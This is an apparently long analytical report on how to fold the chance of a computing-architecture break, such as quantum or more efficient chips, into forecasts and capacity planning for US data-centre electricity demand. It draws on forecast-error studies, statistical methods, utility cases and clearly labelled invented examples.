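Estimates of the probability that a quantum computer will be able to break strong encryption by about 2035 range from under 5% to nearly 50%, a factor of at least ten. The lowest estimate dates from 2020, before the requirements for such a machine fell. Without it, the range is 8% to 49%, a factor of six. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) points out that nobody had built such a machine by December 2026, but that was compatible with every probability in the table.

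### Code-breaking, useful machines and electricity demand

Nearly all these probabilities are about breaking encryption. Even a quantum report on the website of NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, covers when quantum computers will threaten encryption, not how much power they will use.

DARPA (2025) treats industrial utility, worth over a billion dollars, as a separate milestone from breaking RSA-2048. A company might make money by simulating molecules on a machine too small to break RSA-2048, so the probability of code-breaking is not an upper limit on the probability of a useful machine. A government might also build a code-breaker that no company would pay to use.

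Even the encryption benchmark is changing. Shaw argues in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that quantum computers will break elliptic-curve encryption, another common kind, well before RSA-2048. A forecast for one can't be applied directly to the other, and neither shows when quantum computers will matter to a power company.

Companies would have to run about 4,000 large quantum computers to push US demand above the Berkeley range for 2030, as calculated earlier, so one successful code-breaking machine would add very little to demand. Its main use would also shrink as people changed their encryption. The US standards agency plans to phase out today's vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

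A capacity forecaster therefore needs at least two more probabilities after the arrival of a useful machine:

P(demand leaves the range) = P(useful machine in time) × P(mass installation, given a useful machine) × P(large net effect, given mass installation).

The net effect includes the machines' own electricity, the conventional computing they replace, and any extra computing they create. Nobody has published these conditional probabilities, so the following values for 2035 are invented:

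| | Useful machine in time | Mass installation | Large net effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Enthusiast | 70% | 20% | 50% | 7% |

The two results differ by a factor of 350. Disagreement about the arrival date contributes a factor of only 3.5, while mass installation contributes a factor of 20 and the net effect a factor of 5. In this example, another survey about encryption would do little to narrow the gap. Evidence about factory plans, advance orders and the workloads customers run would help more.

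Whether quantum computing arrives in time also depends on the forecast's end year. If a machine becomes useful in 2033, a forecast to 2035 leaves two years for mass installation, and many factories take longer than that to build. A forecast to 2050 would leave 17 years, so the probability of mass installation would have to be much higher.

### A rough probability or an implicit zero

A reader who treats a conditional range as a complete forecast gives the omitted event a probability of zero. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, shows when a rough estimate does better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

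(q − p)² + p × (1 − p).

If the true probability of an event is p, an estimate of q has an expected squared error of (q − p)² + p × (1 − p), and an estimate of zero has an expected squared error of p² + p × (1 − p). An estimate therefore has a lower expected error than zero whenever it is greater than zero and less than twice the true probability.

Suppose the true chance of breaking RSA-2048 by 2035 is 16%, close to Gershteyn and Alber's central figure. Any estimate between zero and 32% would beat a forecast of zero, including the low end of the expert survey (28%) but not the high end (49%). If the true chance were 2%, every survey figure would do worse than zero. Other scoring rules penalize zero more heavily, such as the logarithmic score, which gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens.

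An estimate of about 10% to 50% for the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer arrives by 2035 is rough, but probably better than assuming zero. It is more than speculation, because it draws on hardware records, published algorithms and the views of specialists, and later results can show it to be wrong. But forecasters revise such estimates so often that the second digit is not meaningful.

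The claim that forecasts are speculation is much stronger for a change in national electricity demand. If the true chance of such a change by 2035 is 0.02%, even an estimate of 1% scores worse than an estimate of zero, and using the experts' 28–49% would be a serious mistake. A forecaster could instead say that the chance is probably below a few percent by 2035 and explain which of the three probabilities keeps it low. That would tell readers more than giving no estimate, without claiming to know whether the chance is 0.02% or 2%.

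## Statistical ways to put a break inside the range

A forecaster who accepts even a rough probability of a break can include it in the published range in four ways. They can judge the chance and effect of a break and add them to the existing forecast, measure how far past forecasts missed, fit a model in which breaks recur, or extrapolate a trend that has already continued through changes of hardware. The methods differ mainly in their source of evidence about future breaks.

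### Mixing a forecast with a break and one without

A mixture weights two forecasts by their probabilities. If *b* is the chance of a break in time to matter, F₀(x) is the chance that demand stays below x without a break, and F₁(x) is the same chance with one, then

F(x) = (1 − *b*) × F₀(x) + *b* × F₁(x).

This method applies the coverage formula's weighting to every level of demand instead of a single interval, so the forecaster can read a new interval from the result. The inputs are a no-break distribution, the chance of a break, its possible dates and its effect on demand at each date.

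Take US data centres in 2035, with invented inputs throughout. Without a break, demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 TWh and a standard deviation of 200 TWh. AI servers use 55% of the electricity, last five years and sell in equal numbers every year. If there is a break, the new hardware takes over all sales of AI servers in either January 2031 or January 2034, so by the end of 2035 it makes up either all of them or two-fifths. It either halves the electricity that the replaced servers would have used or, through rebound, doubles it. The four combinations are equally likely:

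| Takeover | Effect on replaced servers | Change in total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | Half the electricity | −27.5% |
| 2034 | Half the electricity | −11% |
| 2031 | Twice the electricity | +55% |
| 2034 | Twice the electricity | +22% |

The forecaster multiplies the no-break distribution by each of the four changes, then combines the results with the original distribution, giving each changed version a weight of *b*/4 and the original a weight of 1 − *b*. A simulation does the same by drawing many values of no-break demand and applying one of the four changes to a share *b* of them.

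| Chance of a break | 90% interval | 99th percentile | Coverage of the original interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 670–1,330 TWh | 1,470 TWh | 90% |
| 5% | 660–1,350 TWh | 1,550 TWh | 89% |
| 10% | 660–1,380 TWh | 1,670 TWh | 87% |
| 20% | 650–1,450 TWh | 1,820 TWh | 84% |
| 50% | 610–1,660 TWh | 1,990 TWh | 75% |

A 10% chance of a break makes the 90% interval only about a tenth wider, because many break outcomes fall within the range that ordinary uncertainty already covered. It moves the 99th percentile by 200 TWh, which matters much more to someone planning for extremes.

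The weak point is that every number about the break comes from judgement. The table varies only *b*, the chance of a break, but the break's size and timing also matter. Doubling the chance from 10% to 20% raises the upper edge of the 90% interval from 1,380 to 1,450 TWh. Keeping it at 10% but assuming that every break comes early and doubles the use of AI servers raises the edge to about 1,570 TWh. The published probabilities for quantum computing are for code-breaking, not for a break in demand, and they don't cover the effects on demand, which matter more in this comparison.

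A forecaster who uses a mixture should therefore also publish the no-break distribution and the assumptions about the break, so that readers can put in their own numbers.

### Intervals from past errors

A forecaster can avoid most of this judgement by using past forecast errors. The forecaster collects old forecasts, measures how far each one missed, and assumes the next forecast will miss by similar amounts. This doesn't require knowing what caused the old errors, so errors from unforeseen changes of technology are included along with those from recessions and bad data.

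Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on EIA's long-term outlooks. They grouped the errors for 18 quantities, such as electricity sales, oil production and the price of natural gas, by horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the year it was for. They estimated the intervals from data for 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009 because EIA updated its reference case that year without updating its scenarios.

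In the simplest version, the forecaster calculates the standard deviation of past percentage errors at each horizon and puts a normal distribution with that standard deviation around the new forecast. This was the best of the four methods tested for 9 of the 18 quantities, and it did significantly better than EIA's scenarios for all 18. On average, the range between EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained only 13.7% of the actual values.

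EIA attaches no probability to its scenarios and usually changes only one or a few assumptions at a time, so the scenarios stay close together. The compounded Berkeley range comes from changing all the uncertain inputs at once and may do much better. But anyone who had treated EIA's scenarios as the limits of what was likely would have been wrong about six times out of seven.

The test also gives a hint about breaks, because it covered the shale boom, when oil production changed quickly and many of EIA's outlooks missed the change. For oil production, the normal distribution based on past errors still did best of the methods, even though those errors came from before the boom. That doesn't mean it predicted the boom well.

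### How often outcomes left the range

In *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (1994), Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues examined forecasts for over 170 parts of the US energy sector and found that a normal distribution doesn't match the frequency of extreme outcomes. A triangular distribution does even worse, because it gives any outcome beyond its end points a probability of zero.

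Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, describes the design. The forecasts were EIA's projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, and they covered 182, 185 and 177 producing or consuming sectors. EIA had published a low, a reference and a high value for each. Shlyakhter assumed that forecasters meant the low-to-high range to contain the outcome 68% of the time, and measured each miss as

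x = (outcome − reference value) / (distance from the reference value to the edge of the range on that side).

An outcome exactly on the edge has an x of 1 or −1. In about a quarter of the cases, x was above 100 or below −100. Shlyakhter dropped these cases, reasoning that uncertainty about the model's inputs could not explain them.

For the rest, he used a distribution in which forecasters understate their uncertainty by a random factor. One parameter, *u*, sets how large that factor tends to be. A value of zero gives the ordinary normal distribution, and the energy forecasts fitted a value of about 3.4. For large misses, Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, gives a shortcut:

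chance of a miss larger than x ≈ e^(−x / (0.7*u* + 0.6)).

With *u* at 3.4, the probability of a miss more than three times the distance to the edge of the range is about 36%, compared with 0.3% under the normal distribution. The full fitted curve implies that about 72% of the remaining outcomes fell outside the range. If the dropped cases also count as misses, the share rises to roughly 80%, not far from what Kaack and colleagues found for later outlooks.

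Physicists were overconfident too, though less so. In Shlyakhter's data on particles and atomic nuclei, between 15% and 30% of old measurements were more than two standard errors from the later value, compared with the 5% expected under a normal distribution.

His remedy is to widen a new range by a factor taken from past errors, but this works badly for the Berkeley study. If the study's range of 521 to 843 TWh were a 68% range (which Smith and colleagues never claimed) and as overconfident as the energy forecasts of the 1980s, a 95% interval would have to extend about nine times as far from the reference case on each side. The upper end would be near 2,400 TWh and the lower end below zero. The factor depends as much on how narrow EIA's old ranges were as on how wrong its forecasts were, so forecasters can't simply apply it to a study that built its range differently.

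### Too few data-centre forecasts

Errors from data-centre forecasts themselves would be better, but there are hardly any. Kaack and colleagues had 31 errors at the shortest horizons and 19 at twelve years, and EIA compares its projections with outcomes for outlooks going back to 1994. For data centres, the Berkeley series has only two forecasts old enough to check, from 2007 and 2016.

A simple rule shows what such a short record can support. If past and future errors come from the same distribution in no particular order, the span from the lowest to the highest of *n* past errors contains the next one with probability

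(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

Two errors give a 33% interval, four give 60%, and a 90% interval requires 19. A forecaster can get a 90% interval from fewer errors by assuming a normal distribution, as Kaack and colleagues did, but then has to estimate the distribution's standard deviation. With two independent errors and no bias, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the estimate. With 29 errors, the number available for forecasts five years ahead, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate.

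Even a count of two errors overstates the evidence, because the two Berkeley forecasts looked ahead by different numbers of years and the "actual" values are themselves model estimates. Forecasts from other organisations would enlarge the sample but add little independent evidence, since many use the same shipment data.

A forecaster who borrows errors from another quantity has to choose which one, and the interval depends heavily on that choice. EIA's five-year-ahead forecasts of national electricity sales had errors with a standard deviation of 4.4%. Applying that to the Berkeley reference case of 649 TWh gives a 90% interval of 605 to 700 TWh, which is implausibly narrow for a load projected to more than triple in six years. The errors for natural gas prices were much larger, and the same calculation (on a logarithmic scale, as Kaack and colleagues recommend for prices) gives 240 to 1,760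 TWh. Data centres probably belong somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from the errors alone.

Even in a longer record, past errors would include the effect of a break only if one happened during that period, and Kaack and colleagues warn that future errors may not resemble past ones. The 2016 miss includes some of the effect of GPUs, so an interval based on it allows for another change of about that size, but little more.

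### Models in which breaks recur

Statisticians can also model the breaks directly. Most forecasting models that account for past breaks use the data since the last one, on the assumption that no more will follow. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), M. Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann present a model that allows for new breaks during the forecast period. In their tests, it predicted US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

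The input is a long series that contains several breaks. The model divides it into regimes, stretches of time in which the same relations hold, and estimates each regime's parameters, such as its average level and variability. It treats these parameters as draws from one common distribution. Regime lengths are evidence of how often breaks happen, and differences between regimes are evidence of how large the breaks are.

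The modeller forecasts by simulating the series forward many times. In each period, the current regime has some chance of ending. If it ends, the simulation draws new parameters from the common distribution and continues with them. The spread of results therefore includes futures with no break, one break or several.

US data-centre electricity use more than doubled between 2000 and 2006, was nearly flat for about a decade, and then grew by 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. That gives the method at most two breaks in 24 years to work from. If the modeller starts by treating every yearly chance of a break from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the chance of at least one more break in the nine years to 2035 is 62%. If the modeller starts with a prior belief centred on 5% a year, it is 44%. With so few breaks in the record, the starting belief still has a large effect on the answer.

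These are also breaks in the growth rate from any cause. The slowdown after 2007 did not come from a new compute architecture, so 62% is not the chance of a new architecture. That may not matter for a forecast of total demand, because a utility needs to allow for any cause. But the model can't separate the causes without more information, and the record contains at most one architecture break.

The size of the next break is harder to estimate. The common distribution would be based on three regimes, with growth of roughly 12%, 1% and 18% a year, so simulated futures would mostly stay near those rates. If a new machine halved data-centre electricity use within five years, use would fall by 13% a year, which is unlike anything in the record.

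Someone fitting the model to computing costs in 1940 would have had the same difficulty. No mixture of the slow prewar regimes would have given much weight to the 55% a year that Nordhaus found for the period afterwards. The modeller could make extreme regimes more probable by choosing a common distribution with longer tails, but choosing how long to make them requires a judgement about unprecedented breaks. In the mixture method, the modeller makes the same kind of judgement explicitly.

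### Trends that ignore the hardware

*How predictable is technological progress?* (J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, 2016) takes a different approach. It uses cost records for 53 technologies to test how well a simple trend would have predicted each one's costs from earlier data. The forecaster doesn't need to know what is inside the product. New designs that keep costs falling at the usual pace are part of the trend, and the method treats any temporary speedup or slowdown they cause as noise.

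Their basic model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the shocks have a standard deviation σ and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the error τ years ahead has a standard deviation of

σ × √(τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ under the square root comes from future shocks. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so by themselves they would make the error grow only with the square root of the horizon. The τ²/*m* comes from the estimated trend. If the estimated yearly rate is slightly wrong, the same error is added every year and none of it cancels. This term is the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the data record. Farmer and Lafond also allow shocks in neighbouring years to be positively correlated, which makes the errors larger.

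Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, a period that provides about six yearly changes. If σ is 0.15 (an invented figure), the forecast's standard deviation is 0.45 five years ahead and 0.77 ten years ahead. The central forecast for ten years is a 19-fold improvement, with a 90% interval from about 5-fold to 67-fold. If the trend were estimated from 20 yearly changes, the interval would narrow to between 7-fold and 49-fold.

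If a photonic or analog chip made computing three times as efficient as the trend by the tenth year, the result would still fall within that range. The forecaster would not have to name the chip or estimate its chances.

The method is much weaker for electricity demand, which also depends on how much computing people do. Suppose the amount of computing ten years ahead is as uncertain as its efficiency, and the two errors are independent. The 90% interval for electricity use then runs from a sixth of the central forecast to six times it. But people compute more when each operation takes less energy, and this rebound would make the two errors move together. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to between 45% and 224% of the central forecast. The width of the range therefore depends heavily on the strength of rebound, which an efficiency trend can't measure.

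Extrapolating electricity or energy use directly avoids that problem but gives up the stable trend. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* describes a study that assumed US energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. The study projected 201 exajoules for 2000, but actual use was 105. In the same piece, the physicist Ashok Gadgil says such projections "discourage searches for underlying driving forces", which leaves the forecaster with no way to adjust when conditions change.

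Because a quantum computer's operations have no fixed equivalent on a GPU, this method absorbs better AI chips but leaves quantum computers out.

### A simulation of data-centre load in the Southeast

Some forecasters already run simulations that could include a break. In the 2026 conference paper *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*, Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues simulated demand in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas 100,000 times. They wanted to check the forecasts that utilities there use to justify new gas plants.

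Manickaraj and colleagues simulated the growth of data-centre load 100,000 times, starting each run from 4.3 GW in 2025. Each run draws one growth rate for the years to 2030 and another for the years to 2035 from a list of 15 published forecasts. In 2031, the middle 75% of the results lie between 6.7 and 11 GW. The utilities' forecasts add up to about 14.3 GW. Only 218 runs exceeded that total, so they put the chance of that much demand at about one in 500.

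That probability depends more on which forecasts are on the list than on what is likely to happen. The 15 forecasts come from seven organisations, and four are IEA scenarios. All 15 have the same weight, although the IEA never said that its scenarios were equally likely. The fastest rate on the list, 27% a year, is the high end of the 2024 Berkeley study, which excluded technological transitions. The slowest is 7% a year to 2030 and 1% a year after that. No run can grow faster than the fastest forecast or slower than the slowest, so if most of the forecasters assumed today's hardware, the results depend on that assumption, however many runs there are.

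The result also depends on when growth slows. The published percentiles fit a switch to the slower growth rates after 2029, a year earlier than the paper describes. On that timing, even the fastest pair of rates reaches only about 14.4 GW by 2031. If the early rates had lasted until 2030, every run that drew the 27% rate, or one in 15, would have passed 14.3 GW. The paper also reports that Georgia's regulator has authorised about 10 GW of generation for new large customers of Georgia Power alone, mainly data centres, which makes the utilities' total for four states look less extreme.

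A second set of runs, the Optimistic Efficiency case, adds technological progress. Each of six improvements has a likelihood, a starting date, a time to full adoption and a range of savings:

| Improvement | Likelihood | Savings | Years to full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cooling | 75% | 6–36% | 8–14 |
| Memory closer to processors | 40% | 2–18% | 20 |
| Optical networking | 40% | 1.5–3.5% | 20 |
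| Established algorithms | 80% | 10–22% | 2 |
| Emerging algorithms | 30% | 11–24% | 4 |
| Highly experimental algorithms | 5% | 15–30% | 12–18 |

If one hardware improvement succeeds, the chance of the next one halves, and the same rule applies to software. With the savings from these improvements, the middle 75% of results for 2031 falls to 4.7–8.7 GW. By 2035, the lowest 2.5% of runs are at or below 3.5 GW, less than the region uses now.

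These are almost the inputs of a mixture, and the 5% chance of highly experimental software resembles a small break, but the distributions don't allow for an architecture break. Manickaraj and colleagues leave out hardware that isn't yet in the experimental stage, arguing that it is unlikely to affect the market within ten years because operators replace machines every four to six. But a cycle that short is a reason to include such hardware, since operators could replace the whole fleet at least once before 2035. Analog in-memory chips would fall under the second improvement in the table. If adoption is steady over its 20-year period, it will be half complete in 2035 and save at most 9%.

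All six improvements can only lower demand. Manickaraj and colleagues mention rebound as a caveat and describe the results as a lower bound, which is fair. But a technology like the GPU, which was more efficient and still raised electricity use, could enter this simulation only as a saving.

A modeller could easily extend this structure by adding a branch for a new architecture with its own likelihood and date. The branch should be able to raise demand as well as lower it. The invented inputs for 2035 earlier in this section have that form.

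### Whether a wider range is less useful

Some of these ranges are too wide to help planners decide anything. An interval from below zero to 2,400 TWh, for example, gives a utility no information it didn't already have.

Statisticians first check that a range is calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall inside it as often as the forecaster states. Among calibrated ranges, they prefer the narrower, or sharper, one. Kaack and colleagues compared methods using the continuous ranked probability score, which measures both calibration and sharpness. The score is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better.

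An invented example shows how the width of a forecast affects its score, where lower is better. Demand has a 90% chance of being 1,000 TWh and a 10% chance of a break that lowers it to 500 TWh. A forecaster who ignores the break and states 1,000 TWh scores 50 on average. One who gives both outcomes their true probabilities scores 45, and one who tries to be safe by calling them equally likely scores 125. In this example, including the break at its true probability improves the score slightly, but exaggerating its probability is much worse than leaving it out.

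Kaack and colleagues built intervals from past forecast errors. These were often much wider than the range of EIA's scenarios but still scored better, because outcomes so often fell outside that range. The width of the intervals usefully showed how little anyone could predict. Kaack and colleagues still recommend publishing scenarios alongside the probabilities, because scenarios show readers which assumptions lead to which results.

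For data centres in 2030, a mixture with a realistic chance of a break would barely change the 90% interval, so the objection hardly applies and the method adds little. In the 2035 example, a 10% chance of a break widened the interval by about 60 TWh. A planner who finds the result too wide to use would have had nearly the same trouble with the original 660 TWh, most of which comes from uncertainty about ordinary demand.

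## Planning for a break that stays outside the range

Planners can prepare for a break in compute architecture even if the forecaster leaves it outside the forecast range. The omission matters to them only if allowing for a break would change what they build, when they build it or who pays.

### How much capacity to build

Operations researchers have a standard rule for choosing capacity when demand is uncertain. They often call it the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few and Co the cost of having one too many. If F is the chance that demand falls short of the planned capacity, one more unit has a chance F of standing idle and a chance 1 − F of being needed. It is worth adding as long as

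(1 − F) × Cu > F × Co.

The planner stops when the two sides are equal, at

F = Cu / (Cu + Co).

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the target is 3/4, or the 75th percentile of demand.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a break that would put demand below the whole no-break range. Break outcomes then account for 5 of the 75 percentage points below the target, so the target moves to the 73.7th percentile of the no-break forecast (0.70 / 0.95 = 73.7%). The table converts these percentiles into TWh using the invented no-break forecast for 2035 from the mixture example. That forecast has a mean of 1,000 TWh and a standard deviation of 200 TWh.

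| Possible break | Target percentile of the no-break forecast | Target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75th | 1,135 TWh |
| 5% chance, below the range | 73.7th | 1,127 TWh |
| 25% chance, below the range | 66.7th | 1,086 TWh |
| 5% chance, above the range | 78.9th | 1,161 TWh |

Ignoring a 5% chance of a fall in demand makes the target about 8 TWh too high, an error of less than 1%. This excess is spread over all US data centres and is roughly what one large power station produces in a year.

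Ignoring a 5% chance of a rise causes an error three times as large as ignoring the same chance of a fall, because only a quarter of no-break outcomes lie above the target. The effect grows as shortages become more expensive. If a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, the target is the 95th percentile, and a 5% chance of an upward break moves it to the top of the no-break forecast. Grid planners may face a ratio like this because blackouts are so expensive.

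Under this rule, the target does not depend on how far demand falls. A break that halves demand gives the same target as one that ends it, because the last unit built stands idle and costs the same in either case. That is reasonable only if the planner can absorb the larger total loss when demand ends.

### The Washington default

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public body that built power plants for utilities in the Pacific Northwest, could not absorb its loss. Electricity demand in the region had grown by 7% a year for 20 years, doubling about every ten. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that growth would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Supply System started building five nuclear plants.

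Energy prices then jumped, demand fell far short of the forecasts, and the Supply System finished only one of the five reactors. In July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds, which promptly lost nearly 90% of their value. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

*Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) explains why each surplus plant can do more harm than the one before. A utility has to recover its fixed costs from whatever electricity it sells. If those costs are 6 cents per kilowatt-hour at forecast sales, they rise to 8 cents when sales are 25% lower. Higher prices may then lead customers to use even less. The newsvendor rule leaves out this feedback because it treats every surplus unit as equally costly.

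Dozens of utilities had agreed to pay for two of the plants whether or not they ever ran, but these contracts did not protect the bondholders. In June 1983, in *Chemical Bank v. Washington Public Power Supply System*, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities among them had lacked the authority to sign, and the default followed within weeks.

The collapse in demand growth is a fair guide to the cost of a downward architecture break, even though no new technology caused it, because a half-built power plant loses its customers whatever the reason. Bessasparis and colleagues at the energy consultancy E3 draw this parallel and list more efficient chips among the things that could end the data centre boom.

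### Waiting, and who pays for a mistake

The newsvendor also buys only once, whereas a utility can often build in stages. Suppose a plant costs *K*, a break with probability *q* would make it useless, and the utility will know in a few years whether the break is coming. Waiting adds a delay cost *D*, but the utility then builds only if there is no break. Waiting is cheaper on average if

(1 − *q*) × (*K* + *D*) < *K*,

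which is the same as *D* < *K* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

In November 2026, West Virginia approved a gas plant costing $2.5 billion. Utility Dive's *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026) reports that consumer advocates and environmental groups objected to the demand projections and the risk for customers. Waiting makes sense only if the utility learns something in the meantime. Even then, for a $2.5 billion plant, a 5% chance of a break would justify waiting only if the delay cost less than about $130 million. A 25% chance would justify a delay costing up to about $830 million.

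The rule also assumes that whoever chooses the capacity pays for the mistakes. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a report for an environmental group, points out that regulated utilities generally profit from expanding their assets, while other customers would probably pay for plants that data centres turn out not to need.

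Letting a utility bear only part of the cost of a surplus can distort the decision more than leaving out a break. If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus but the utility bears only a third of the surplus cost, its target rises from the 75th percentile to 3 / (3 + 1/3), or the 90th. In the 2035 example, that adds about 120 TWh. If the utility earns more on an idle plant than it loses, the rule sets no upper limit.

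### Stress cases and robust plans

The calculations so far need a probability that nobody has estimated well. Planners can avoid relying on it by running a stress case, which shows what would happen to a plan if the break occurred. *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting* (Navarro and Knoll, 2026), a paper for US utility regulators, gives an example with an invented utility called Pacifica. Pacifica has requests for 8,000 MW from ten large projects, and the five that are far enough along to count have contracts for 4,180 MW. In one scenario, a breakthrough in computing efficiency cuts these customers' demand to about 30% of their contracts, or 1,254 MW. In another, AI expands so fast that all 8,000 MW connect by 2032.

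Pacifica's main forecast could be far too high in the breakthrough scenario. Its customers must pay for at least 80% of their contracted capacity, so Navarro and Knoll use 80%, or 3,344 MW, as the expected load. But the minimum bill guarantees only revenue, and customers with better chips could pay for 3,344 MW while using barely a third of it.

Planners still have to decide how severe the stress case should be and how much to spend on surviving it. That decision implies a probability for that case, even if they don't state one. Spending $50 million to avoid a loss of $1 billion pays off on average only if the chance of that loss is at least 5%.

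*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, sets out robust decision making, a method that makes this implied probability visible. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast and run it through many simulated futures. They look for the conditions in which it does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. One common measure is regret, the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best plan for that future.

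In an invented example, a utility could turn out to need one, three or five new plants. Each surplus plant costs $1 billion and each missing one $3 billion. The utility can also build two plants and prepare sites for three more at $0.2 billion each. Building on a prepared site later costs an extra $0.5 billion.

| Plan | Regret if demand falls (1 plant needed) | Regret without a break (3 needed) | Regret if demand rises (5 needed) |
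|---|---|---|---|
| Build one | 0 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Build three | $2 billion | 0 | $6 billion |
| Build five | $4 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| Build two, prepare three sites | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

The staged plan is never the best, but its regret never exceeds $2.1 billion, and a cautious planner might choose it for that reason alone. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the staged plan beats building three plants on average when the total chance of a break exceeds about 34%. The regulator then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, which is much easier than agreeing on whether it is 5% or 8%.

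If a break could only lower demand, its probability would have to exceed 73% for the staged plan to do better than building three plants. Most of the plan's advantage therefore comes from being able to add plants quickly. People tend to overlook this when they think of a new architecture only as a way to save power.

### Signposts for computing hardware

A staged plan needs a way to decide when to start the next stage. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues developed one for water management in the Netherlands in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each measure, such as a dike of a certain height, would stop being good enough. They then map which measures could follow it, choose signposts to monitor, and set trigger values at which they will act. The triggers have to come early enough to leave time to put the next measure in place.

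Here is how a utility or grid operator might apply this to computing hardware. The trigger values are illustrations, and a planner would have to test them against local conditions.

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity a complete server uses per task | An independent test finds that a new architecture needs less than a fifth as much as current GPU servers for equally good results | Run stress cases with demand both falling and rising |
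| Firm orders for new architectures | Orders reach 5% of the accelerator shipments expected two years ahead | Add the hardware to the forecast with its own power draw and lifetime |
| Share of accelerator sales | A new architecture wins 10% of a year's sales | Review every plant and line on which construction has not started |
| Metered peak load of established data centres | The total falls 15% below the previous year's while the sites stay open | Postpone the next stage and offer the spare capacity to other customers |
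| Requests to expand existing sites | Operators installing new hardware ask for 20% more capacity | Start building on a prepared site |
| Quantum computers | A customer orders machines drawing 50 MW or more at one site | Study the local grid, but leave the national forecast alone |

The first three signposts give the earliest warning. With steady sales and machines that last five years, an architecture with 10% of one year's sales makes up only 2% of the installed base, so demand will have hardly changed by the third trigger. But these three work only for hardware that someone is already tracking. Metered load and expansion requests would show a change from any source, including one nobody had anticipated, though only after it had begun.

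Data centres' metered load is already well below the capacity they request. Navarro and Knoll cite the Texas grid operator's finding that data centres in service peaked at an average of 49.8% of requested capacity. A trigger that responds to load below 70% of requested capacity would therefore go off immediately, even without any new hardware. Comparing each established site's load with its own earlier load would avoid this false alarm.

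Signposts are also less useful for projects that take a long time to build. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. A warning two years ahead could come in time to cancel a gas plant that is still being planned, but much of the money for a long transmission line may already be spent by then.

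### Maryland's argument from changing chips

At least one public body, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, has used the pace of hardware change to challenge a forecast. It did so in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter and detailed comments sent to PJM, which runs the power grid in Maryland and all or parts of a dozen other states. The Counsel represents household customers, who could have to pay for unneeded power lines and plants.

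Utilities in PJM's area wanted the 2026 forecast to include about 60 GW of new large loads by 2030, nearly all for data centres. The previous year's forecast had included 33 GW. The new figure equalled 37% of the region's summer peak in 2025. Most of the Counsel's objections had little to do with architecture. For example, it objected that developers were filing requests for several sites at once, and that building everything would take more money than the estimated data centre investment for the whole country.

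One objection does concern hardware. The Counsel notes that the most advanced chips have an estimated useful life of under five years, while the grid expansion planned for them will take much longer. Operators will probably have replaced those chips by the time the lines are ready. If data centres adopted a breakthrough that needs less electricity, the grid could not adapt in the same way, and its customers would be left with "huge amounts of stranded assets", equipment they no longer need but still have to pay for.

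The Counsel is right about the timing but goes too far in expecting new machines to need less electricity overall. It mentions rebound, but also cites 2000 to 2018, when it says computing grew enormously without using much more electricity. Data centre demand has surged since then, so that period is a weak guide.

The Counsel's remedies would also help more with speculative projects than with new hardware. It asks PJM to sort the requested load into three bands: high confidence for projects with signed contracts or verified financial commitments, moderate for those a company officer vouches for in a letter, and low for the rest. Auctions that secure power plants about three years ahead would rely mainly on the high-confidence band, while long-term transmission planning could also include the moderate one.

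Those bands rank projects by how likely someone is to build them. A fully financed GPU data centre would count as high-confidence load even if better chips were going to halve its consumption in 2032. The Counsel's proposal to ask developers which processors they have ordered would help more, because PJM could use the answers as a signpost.

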